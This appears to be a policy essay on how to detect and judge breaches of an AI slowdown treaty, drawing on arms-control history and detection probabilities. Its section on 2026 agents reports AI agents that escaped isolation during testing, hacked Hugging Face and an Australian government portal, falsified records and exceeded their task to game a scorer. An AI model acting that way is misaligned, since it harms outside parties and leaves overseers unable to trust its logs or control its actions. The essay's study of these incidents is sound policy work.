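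The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. For years Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container to foreign officials and journalists. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can tell a missile's range from a display.

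To protect its sources, the United States kept secret much of its evidence that Russia had breached the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Its NATO allies endorsed the finding in December 2018, but Russia never accepted it and made accusations of its own, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The breach had become more important by late 2018, because the United States believed that Russia had deployed multiple battalions of the disputed missile. The treaty ended in August 2019.

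| Case | Main doubts | Time from first complaint to admission | Did the agreement survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sverdlovsk** | What happened; what the work was for | 12 years | Yes |
| **Yellow rain** | Whether any attack happened; who supplied it | Never settled between the governments | Yes |
| **Krasnoyarsk** | Whether the rule covered the radar | 6 years | Yes, until the United States left in 2002 |
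| **9M729** | The missile's range and purpose; later, how much it mattered | No admission in the 6 years before the treaty ended | No |

Four famous cases cannot show how often ambiguity ruins agreements, partly because disputes that officials settled quietly are less likely to become famous. Still, the strength of the evidence does not explain which agreements survived. Political change in Moscow produced the two admissions. The INF Treaty also did not bind China, and American officials gave China's growing missile force as another reason to leave. An accused government also had little to gain from admitting a breach early, because it could sustain a denial for years.

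### The agents of 2026

In each of those cases, the accused government knew what its own people had done or could have found out. But in 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computers without the knowledge of the company running them.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. They broke into the platform's servers on July 11 and gained wider access the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran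 their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it announced the break-in on July 16. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security staff received an alert about their own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the company and the public on July 21. Even then, the two companies gave "materially different" accounts of how the agents had got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

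OpenAI could have understood the danger much sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 either did not know about the messages or did not see their importance, and the tests resumed.

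The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass a test, without malicious intent. A month later, METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Most already had an answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The attack did not improve their scores. Many of their tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

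"Intent" therefore has more than one meaning here. No human at OpenAI ordered the attack, but the agents meant to break in. Some reasoned that they were probably exceeding their task and carried on. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, so the company had unintentionally encouraged it.

METR's team had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. The team also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. A lab's logs can therefore be false even if everyone at the lab is honest, which is a risk for any treaty that relies on them. The Decoder reports that soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and before these findings came out, METR called on companies to record such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst of them, ideally with independent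 researchers.

The Australian case was much smaller but took longer to come out. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

- By August 12, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of billions of past agent runs.
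- On September 10 OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.
- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.
- On September 24 the government told the public, 97 days after the breach.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers and "took actions we did not intend". It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

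Ministers agreed that the breach was unacceptable and did little harm. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other official websites appeared normal. But documents released in November show that, before turning to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

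OpenAI had been free to decide whether to report the breach. In November Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that a new regulator could penalise them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law.

### What a rival would have concluded

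Australia is an American ally, and Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been no malice. Chinese officials would have had less reason to assume good faith if the target had been a laboratory in Shanghai or the health ministry in Beijing.

They would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents exploiting previously unknown security flaws and stealing passwords and private code, as an intelligence agency might well do. For five days after the victim's announcement, nobody would have claimed responsibility. Then an American company would have explained that its software had been trying to cheat on an exam, which is true as far as anyone can tell but sounds like a poor excuse. Within about five weeks, the company's account of the motive would have changed, as is common in both honest investigations and cover stories.

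OpenAI missed the warnings when its agents escaped in May, and it kept testing them until July. A suspicious official would conclude that the company had seen the escape and accepted the result. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for these tests for a good reason, to measure what the models could do, but a rival could easily believe it had done so to make an attack possible.

In the first week, Chinese officials would probably have suspected an American operation, and some would have gone on suspecting one after that. The best evidence against this would have been that OpenAI later named itself, published embarrassing details and let outsiders examine the records. But those outsiders were also American, and they could publish only what OpenAI did not redact.

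A case like the Medicare breach might have caused less alarm at first, because the data were dull. But if Beijing had discovered the intrusion by itself, it would have asked why nobody had warned it and learned that OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before sending an email. The Australian delay came partly from a slow internal review and an overlooked inbox, neither of which a rival could have seen.

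Neither incident involved forbidden AI development, but a similar one could. In July the same agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents with that kind of access might start a training job that nobody had approved, and the lab's managers could then sincerely deny it.

### When a state answers for a company or an AI agent

A company's conduct does not become the act of a state just because it provokes anger. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army or a ministry, even when officials exceed their orders. It is responsible for the conduct of private people or companies mainly when the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority, when they act on the state's instructions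 or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts their conduct as its own.

The legal test for state control of a private group is strict. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this support did not by itself make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. It had not been proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, licensing a lab, subsidising it or buying its products would not turn all its acts into acts of the state.

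No published account suggests that the American government directed the OpenAI agents, so under these rules neither intrusion was an American act. Both would have been if an American intelligence agency had been running the same agents. The Commission's articles predate AI agents, and no international court has yet ruled on a case involving one. But an AI agent has no legal personality, and is most naturally seen as an instrument of whoever runs it. A ministry would have to answer for a soldier who disobeyed orders, so it could hardly escape responsibility by saying that its software had disobeyed.

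Many labs fall between a private company and a ministry. A company may train one model for the public and another for the army in the same data centre. Chinese companies may have state shareholders and Communist Party committees, but state ownership alone does not make a company's actions acts of the state. American officials would probably doubt that a large Chinese lab had broken a treaty without its government's permission. Chinese officials might think the same about an American lab with Pentagon contracts.

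A state may have breached a duty to prevent harm even if the harmful act was not its own. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The duty requires effort rather than success, and a government that could not reasonably have known of a danger has not breached the duty.

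For the summer's incidents, the legal question would be what Washington knew and could have done. OpenAI's own warnings would matter only if they had reached the government or should have. This gives governments an awkward incentive to leave reporting to the companies, so that they can truthfully say they didn't know. Pleading ignorance would be harder now that it is widely known that such agents can escape. Governments also disagree about how far the duty is binding in cyberspace, and some treat it as a voluntary standard there.

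A state can become responsible for a private group's actions after they have begun, as Iran did during the hostage crisis. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 as Iran's act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The militants' conduct became Iran's once the country's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. A government could likewise become responsible for a lab's illegal training run by praising the lab for it or taking over the resulting model.

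An AI treaty could make each party responsible for every lab under its jurisdiction, instead of relying on the general rules of state responsibility. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a similar clause. It makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires them to authorise and supervise the companies. Such a clause in an AI treaty would remove the argument over whether a company was acting for the state, but it would not show that the government had meant to cheat. A party could therefore be responsible for a breach and still deserve a milder response than one that had ordered it.

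### An undeclared cluster at high load

Suppose two states have signed a slowdown agreement that caps any training run at 10^25 FLOP. Every quarter, each must also report all sites with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. One state's analysts then notice an unreported building in the other's territory that has drawn about 14 megawatts around the clock for 40 days.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the building could hold 10,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, they could perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 40 days, which would break the cap only if more than about 72% of those operations went into a single run.

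It may be unclear whether a breach happened at all. The power reading does not prove that the building contains AI chips, because a cryptocurrency mine also runs day and night. Inspectors could settle this by visiting and counting the chips, but to learn about the training run they would need the operator's records or a sealed check.

A breach can be ambiguous because the rule itself is unclear. The host government of an unreported site may say that the operator was still testing the equipment and that the site would have appeared in the next quarterly report. The treaty may not specify whether a site must be reported when the chips arrive, when they first run or when customers start using them. The congressmen who visited Krasnoyarsk faced the same problem because the radar there was unfinished. More photographs of the building would not resolve the dispute, and the two states would have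 to agree on when a site becomes reportable.

**Who was responsible?** The building belongs to a private cloud company with three customers. One customer, a subsidiary of a firm from the accusing state, uses an AI agent to manage its experiments, and the agent may have launched more jobs than anyone requested. Contracts and account records could show who used which chips. But the host government has the duty to report, so if the report was due, the government has breached that duty no matter who was renting the chips. The government might not be responsible for the training itself under general international law, but a clause like the one in the Outer Space Treaty would make it responsible.

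A breach can be ambiguous because it is unclear whether the host state intended it. For example, an operator may produce a declaration form that it sent to a ministry two months earlier, and the ministry may say nobody opened it. The Medicare affair makes this easier to believe than it sounds. A time-stamped copy on the ministry's server would support the story. It would count against the host state if the operator had disguised the power supply, or if officials had denied the site existed before finding the form.

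It may be unclear whether the breach mattered. If half the computing served customers, no single run could have exceeded 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the cap. If one run took 80%, it reached 1.1 × 10^25, about a tenth over the cap. A tenth more computing would probably make little difference to a model, but inspectors would have to test the model to be sure. The missing declaration could matter more than the run, because if the host's records can omit 10,000 chips by accident, its rival has to wonder what else is missing.

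Within days of a visit, the rival could prove the failure to report, if the parties agree on when the report was due. The charge of forbidden training might take months to prove or drop. A government that announces both together as "a secret training programme" would repeat Haig's mistake, and might spend years defending the charge it could not prove.

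## How much evidence should count as a breach

A government that suspects a breach can make two mistakes. It can miss a real breach, or it can accuse a country that has complied. Better evidence makes both less likely, but with the evidence it already has, a government can usually reduce one risk only by increasing the other. If analysts report every unexplained building that draws more than 1 megawatt, they will find small secret clusters but also flag many factories. If they raise the threshold to 20 megawatts, they will flag fewer factories but miss the small clusters. This trade-off matters more for doubt about what happened than for the other four kinds of doubt about a breach.

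### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 5% of the sites inspectors test are cheating, and that the test catches 90% of cheating sites but wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones. Out of 1,000 sites, the test would flag 45 of the 50 that are cheating and about 47.5 of the 950 that are compliant. The chance that a flagged site is cheating is therefore 45 ÷ (45 + 47.5), or about 49%. Although the test seems accurate, a flagged site is slightly more likely to be compliant than cheating, because compliant sites far outnumber cheating ones.

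A second, independent test of the same quality would flag 40.5 of the 45 cheats but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 honest sites, so a site that tests positive twice has about a 94% chance of cheating. But inspectors who require two positives would catch only 81% of the cheats instead of 90%.

These figures depend heavily on the 5% we started with. A government that thought 30% of the sites were cheating would conclude from one positive test that the chance the tested site was cheating was 89%. One that started from 1% would conclude it was 15%. Both would be reasoning correctly, and because no such treaty exists, nobody knows the true rate of cheating. So an argument between two governments about a test result can really be a disagreement about how far to trust each other.

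A determined state can also make the test less reliable. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. If that halved the detection rate to 45%, the chance that a flagged site was cheating would fall from 49% to 32%, because the test would flag fewer cheating sites but as many honest ones as before.

False alarms add up when checks are repeated. If inspectors check 100 compliant sites every month with a test that wrongly flags 1% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and they would average about 12 a year. A treaty that treated every flag as a breach would probably not last long. To average one false alarm a year, the inspectors would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

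### Signals from the same source

The second test raises the chance of cheating to 94% only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the first test measures a building's heat by satellite and the second measures its power use. A cryptocurrency mine would fail both. If 60% of the honest sites that failed the first test also failed the second, failing both would raise the chance of cheating only to 40.5 ÷ (40.5 + 28.5), or about 59%.

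Two intelligence agencies may each report a secret cluster because they talked to the same informant, and officials who see both reports may think that one confirms the other. A power reading and an employee's testimony make a better pair, because a cryptocurrency mine could explain the power use but would not lead an employee to describe a secret training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared labs or chips, so inspectors would have some choice of separate sources.

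Extra tests also add little if they all cover the same route. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, their chance of catching a careful cheat is close to 30%.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments faced the same problem in the test-ban talks of 1963, which stalled with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States demanding seven. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, a negotiator explains that if a "wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious, inspectors would visit the site and look for signs of a test.

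Suppose seismologists could not explain 20 tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three visits to sites chosen at random would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. In practice inspectors would have visited the most suspicious sites first and done better, but even seven visits would have left considerable doubt.

Seismology could help estimate the chance of detecting a nuclear test, but not how high that chance needed to be. According to Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a government that wants to be sure of noticing a test might demand a 90% chance of detection, while one that mainly wants to deter tests might think 30% enough, because few leaders would risk being caught. He finds no objective way to choose between these standards.

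The history of the American demand supports him. Time reports that in 1960 Washington suggested 20 inspections and Moscow offered three, and that Moscow withdrew its offer the following year, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After Khrushchev revived the offer in December 1962, Kennedy wrote back that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped for a similar move in return. The United States lowered its demand to seven the following February.

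Better instruments justified some of this retreat. According to The Harvard Crimson, the American government still believed a state could hide underground tests below five kilotons, while critics thought advances in seismology had made its insistence on inspections look unwarranted. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement inside the Kennedy administration about how many inspections were necessary.

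In April the United States and Britain reportedly proposed a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or a little over four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The proposal failed, and the two sides removed the need for inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Because they could not agree on how much doubt to tolerate, underground testing continued legally, which was surely worse for both than an occasional secret test would have been.

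### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On August 16, 1997, seismographs recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL.

The tremor's location made a nuclear test very unlikely. Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, report that a prototype of the treaty's data centre had automatically located the tremor about an hour afterwards, even though the treaty's nearest station was not working. The source was under the Kara Sea, roughly 100 kilometres from the test site, where the water is about 400 metres deep. Records from a station in Finland showed the pattern of an earthquake, and an aftershock followed four hours later.

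But on August 28 The Washington Times reported that American officials suspected a secret test. The US government then said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics", though it had reached no conclusion. Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology. Its foreign ministry suggested that the charge was linked to the coming US Senate debate over the treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*.

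Nilsen (1997) reports that a classified US Air Force study had found by mid-September that the tremor was most likely an earthquake, but other officials were still calling the event "unresolved" later that month. The CIA did not announce that the tremor had not been nuclear until November 4, 80 days after it occurred. Even then, the agency would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) contrasts this with the view of many respected seismologists.

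The suspicion may have arisen partly because the tremor coincided with activity at the nearby test site. The CIA concluded that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons there in mid-August, and a panel of outside experts agreed. But the treaty does not ban every experiment with weapons, and if Russia often carried out permitted ones, the activity was weak evidence of an explosion. Russia's atomic energy minister correctly called the tremor an earthquake, but in the same interview he said that the test site had closed down, according to the Arms Control Association. If American officials doubted that the site had closed, they had a reason to doubt his explanation of the tremor too.

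Richards and Kim thought that the monitoring system had worked well but that the government had handled its results badly. They added that officials may need to decide quickly even though the best data arrive only days or weeks later. In this case, an early statement based on poor evidence made the better evidence harder to accept, because officials who agreed that the event was an earthquake would have to explain why they had taken so long. AI inspectors could face the same difficulty if a government announced a suspicious power reading before anyone had examined the site's records.

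### Which breaches should matter

Even when a breach is certain, it may be too small to justify a response. American officials argued about this throughout the 1970s and 1980s in relation to agreements that limited Soviet missiles.

Supporters of the strictest view said that every violation mattered, because a country that overlooked small breaches would not be believed when it objected to large ones. Krass replies that monitors who must catch every small breach need more sensitive systems, which inevitably produce more false alarms. False alarms would be a serious problem for a cap on the share of a lab's computing. With a 6% auditing error, a lab that used exactly its permitted 20% could easily appear to be over the limit.

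Others wanted to count only militarily significant violations, those large enough to affect the balance of power. For AI, a training run 10% over the cap would probably not qualify, but a secret site with 100,000 chips would. This standard produces fewer false alarms but is hard to defend in public. Krass gives the example of a proposed ban on making nuclear explosives. Each year, a country might have secretly added an amount equal to 1% of the American stockpile without being reliably detected. That would hardly have changed the balance, but it would have been enough material for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, warned that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of The New York Times.

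The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations added a time requirement. They considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if American intelligence would detect any significant cheating soon enough for the United States to respond effectively. Brown argued that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time. When one senator objected to the word "adequately", Brown replied that the judgment would depend on the alternative. For AI, the alternative to an imperfect slowdown would probably be a race with no inspectors.

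Conservative critics disagreed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that undetected violations would be insignificant, arguing that the Soviet Union had not been deterred and that its breaches had often mattered militarily. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification. It still wanted to detect threats in time, but also wanted treaties that would produce fewer ambiguous situations. Krass considers the new word little more than a way to break with earlier presidents, because some ambiguity will always remain and somebody still has to decide how much is tolerable.

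Effective verification has since become the usual American test. *Verification and the New START Treaty* (DeSutter, 2010) divides it into two steps. Officials first ask how likely they are to detect a violation in time, given the treaty's wording, the available monitoring and the other side's ability to hide what it does. They then weigh this against the other side's record, the danger from a violation and the difficulty of responding. DeSutter, a former assistant secretary of state for verification, concluded that New START, the 2010 American-Russian nuclear treaty, failed the test.

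In *New START Verification*, Thielmann (2010) applied much the same test and concluded that the treaty passed. He thought inspections, data exchanges and satellites would together reveal any significant violation in time, and that the elaborate checks of the Cold War guarded against implausible kinds of cheating. DeSutter put more weight on Russia's record and on what its forces could do without technically breaking the rules.

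Politics also affected such judgements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recalls that DeSutter said while in office that the detailed verification measures of an earlier nuclear treaty were no longer necessary. It also cites a report that many Republican senators were judging New START by a markedly different standard from the one they had applied to President George W. Bush's 2002 treaty, which had no verification provisions. The "effective verification" standard gives governments useful questions to ask but doesn't tell them how to weigh the answers, so if an AI treaty promised only effective verification, each government would decide later what that required.

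### How AI progress shortens the warning

Brown's double bind worked because a country needed years to build enough missiles to matter. It is weaker for AI because a site with a few thousand chips may be important but hard to find. As chips multiply and algorithms improve, a breach that was insignificant when governments signed a treaty might become significant.

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain a lead that its rival cannot offset. Inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering it each month, and the rival then needs three months to respond. Inspectors therefore have nine months to find the project, and their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the project needs only six months. The rival still needs three months to respond, which leaves inspectors only three, and their chance of finding the project in time falls to 49%.

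To get back to 87%, inspectors would need a 49% chance of discovery each month instead of 20%. Without better sensors or more access, they could reach that only by accepting weaker evidence, which would cause more false alarms. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a doubling is plausible.

Governments could recover some of the lost time by preparing their responses in advance. If the rival in the faster case needed only one month to respond, the chance of finding the project in time would be 67%. Judging the evidence faster would also help. Amodei says American companies usually lead by 6 to 12 months, and the 80 days Washington took to judge the tremor would be between a fifth and almost half of that lead.

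### Why a leader and a follower would disagree

How sure a government needs to be of a breach before it acts depends on the harm from ignoring a real breach (M) and the harm from acting against an honest party (F). It should act once the probability of a breach exceeds F ÷ (F + M). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10% if ignoring a real breach would be nine times as harmful as acting against an honest party.

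A follower has good reason to choose the lower figure, because a secret advance by the leader might put the leader permanently out of reach, while the follower's own might only narrow the gap. The leader also has more valuable methods to protect from inspectors, so it would probably want stronger evidence before having to let them in. Daley goes further in War on the Rocks, arguing that a leader which expects a lasting, decisive advantage has no incentive to accept any monitoring, because early warning would help its rival catch up.

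This changes if the lead is short. An American government that believed it was only six months ahead could fear being overtaken as much as China feared being left behind, and fear of the other gaining a decisive advantage would lower both governments' thresholds for evidence. The country that is behind may also value secrecy more than warning. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States in 1963, yet it wanted fewer inspections. China might likewise want early warning of American breaches but few inspectors in its own data centres. Each side would want a lower threshold for the other than for itself, but an agreement would have to apply the same one to both.

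### Different standards for different responses

Different responses should require different levels of evidence. A confidential question does an honest country very little harm, so a 10% chance of a breach is enough to justify one. An inspection exposes some secrets, so it should require a higher probability. A penalty can seriously damage an honest party and the agreement, so it should require a probability well above 90%, and the breach should be significant. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous evidence, which starts with requests for clarification, moves to focused investigations and then more intrusive checks, and ends with temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties.

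The table uses the same 100 sites, which inspectors check every month. As before, the first check wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. The two later checks are independent, and each wrongly flags 5% of the compliant sites that reach it. Each of the three checks catches 90% of cheats.

| Response | Evidence required | Honest sites affected | Cheating sites affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | One positive | About 12 a year | 90% |
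| **Inspection** | Two independent positives | About 3 every five years | 81% |
| **Penalty** | Three independent positives | About 1 every 33 years | 73% |

Inspectors would ask honest operators many questions but almost never punish them. About a quarter of cheats would escape a penalty. That may be acceptable, because a 73% chance of being caught is a strong deterrent if the penalty is large enough. If the checks shared a weakness, more honest operators would be punished and more cheats would escape.

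Separate standards have two drawbacks. First, an early question warns a cheating state, which can then start destroying evidence. The treaty could require a state to preserve the relevant records as soon as it receives a question, and moving thousands of chips out of a building monitored by satellite would look suspicious. Second, a state could commit several small breaches, each below the standard for a penalty. Inspectors should therefore judge repeated breaches together, since ten unexplained shortfalls in chip counts can matter even if a single one does not.

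Delay is a more serious objection. The United States began raising concerns about Russia's 9M729 missile in 2013 but did not call a meeting of the INF Treaty's commission until October 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A three-year delay like this would make an AI agreement useless. But the remedy is to inspect sooner, which the lower standard for inspections makes possible, rather than to punish on weaker evidence.

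Questions can also leak and turn into public accusations, as the suspicions about Novaya Zemlya did. That risk is greatest when questions are rare. If each side received a dozen a year and nearly all had innocent answers, a leaked question would be much less alarming.

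## Who judges a suspected breach, and how quickly

The two governments could apply the standard of evidence themselves in private talks, or they could leave it to an international technical staff (a secretariat), a council of member states or an outside tribunal. An agreement could also combine these, for example by having one body establish the facts and another choose the response.

| | Who may raise a concern | Who sees the evidence | Who can block a finding | Usual time |
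|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private talks** | Either party | The two governments | Either party | Months or years |
| **Technical secretariat** | Its inspectors or a member state | Inspectors, then member governments | The accused, by refusing access | Weeks, if the accused cooperates |
| **Political council** | Any member | Council members | Any member with a veto | Days if members agree, otherwise no limit |
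| **Outside tribunal** | A party to the dispute | The judges and both parties, often the public | Nobody, but the loser may ignore it | Years |

### Questions in private

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle doubts about compliance with their first agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defences. Its delegates met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise any concern, and neither could publish the discussions without the other's consent. The commission did not vote or issue verdicts.

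One question it settled arose in 1973, when the Americans noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. New missile launchers were illegal, but the Soviet delegates said these silos were protected posts from which crews would control existing missiles. The Americans kept watching, found that later intelligence supported this explanation, and closed the matter in early 1977. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos from satellites during construction work, and the Americans eventually cut the shelters to about half their size.

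The commission could not settle the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet delegates kept describing as a satellite tracker. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission an "Orwellian memory hole". He had a point, because a body that needs both sides' agreement cannot rule against a violator that denies everything. But it can clear a party that has complied, which is valuable when most alarms are false. Because the Americans had asked about the silos in private, they could accept the answer without retracting a public charge.

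An AI commission would have to work much faster than one that took over three years to close a question about silos. It would need permanent staff in both capitals who could meet the day either side raised a question, including engineers who could understand the answer.

### Inspections on demand

A secretariat can gather evidence of its own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The procedure has strict time limits:

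1. The accuser sends its request to the convention's Executive Council and the head of its secretariat. The accused learns which site the inspectors want to visit at least 12 hours before they reach the country.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
3. Inspectors must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of entering the country. They may spend up to 72 more hours negotiating its boundary, but must get inside within 108 hours of arrival.
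4. The visit lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.
5. The final report is due within 30 days of the visit, and the Council then considers whether there was a breach.

If the inspectors arrive after the minimum notice, the first four steps take at most 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days. Including the report, the procedure takes about 38 days. That is more than a fifth of a six-month lead in AI, but less than half of the 80 days Washington spent on the tremor near Novaya Zemlya.

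In the second step, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, so the accused cannot block it with the help of a few allies. The host can use managed access to limit what inspectors see, but it has no right to refuse the visit.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. In 2018, the United States declared Iran in breach without asking for one. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify it. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has spent five days cleaning up, the accuser is embarrassed and a guilty state seems innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. After so many years without a request, making the first would be even more serious. The procedure may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

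Inspections that require no accusation have a much better record. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 short-notice inspections each per year, and together they carried out 328 before the inspections stopped in 2020. Under an AI agreement, each government could have a yearly quota of visits to use without giving a reason. It could then visit a data centre it suspected of a breach without announcing its suspicion.

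### North Korea, 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, made a request that amounted to an accusation. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, only once and had obtained about 90 grams. The agency's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated.

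On February 9, 1993, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. The agency's board studied the American photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. On March 12, 31 days after Blix's request, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on April 1, but China opposed sanctions.

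North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, a day before it was due to take effect. The next spring it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its past plutonium production. The Clinton administration sought sanctions, planned to send more troops to South Korea and considered bombing the nuclear complex. The crisis eased in June 1994, when former President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and helped restart talks. The agreement that October froze North Korea's plutonium production but postponed the special inspection, which never took place.

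Blix does not deserve blame for this. His inspectors had found a real discrepancy, and ignoring it would have shown other countries that they could safely make false declarations. But after a refusal, the agency could do little except refer the case to the Security Council, where the great powers disagreed. The American photographs also helped North Korea portray the agency as working for Washington. An AI secretariat would need other ways to investigate a doubt, such as the sealed tests described earlier, before it reported a refusal. It would also be more convincing if it could show evidence from its own instruments.

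### A council with two vetoes

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give the final decision to a political body, an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, with a technical body working under it. They want to keep the Council small so that it can act quickly.

Under the draft's dispute article, any party may raise a concern about another, even if the situation is only ambiguous, by notifying the accused and the head of the technical body. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. If the accuser is still dissatisfied, it can go to the Council and ask for a challenge inspection, for which the host must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions before it decides whether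 there was a violation.

If the Council took one day to order an inspection, inspectors could be on site a week after the complaint. A week is about 4% of a six-month lead, so a worried government would lose little by waiting for the facts before acting.

It could wait much longer for a ruling. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can't rule against either without its consent. A government might accept a finding that one of its companies had broken the rules, especially if denial would end an agreement it valued. The two could also agree on a ruling about a third country. But if Washington accused Beijing of running a secret state project and Beijing denied it, the Council would only be a place to discuss the dispute in private, with deadlines. The deadlines could even do harm, because once they had passed without a ruling, the accuser could say that it had tried the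 legal route and was free to act.

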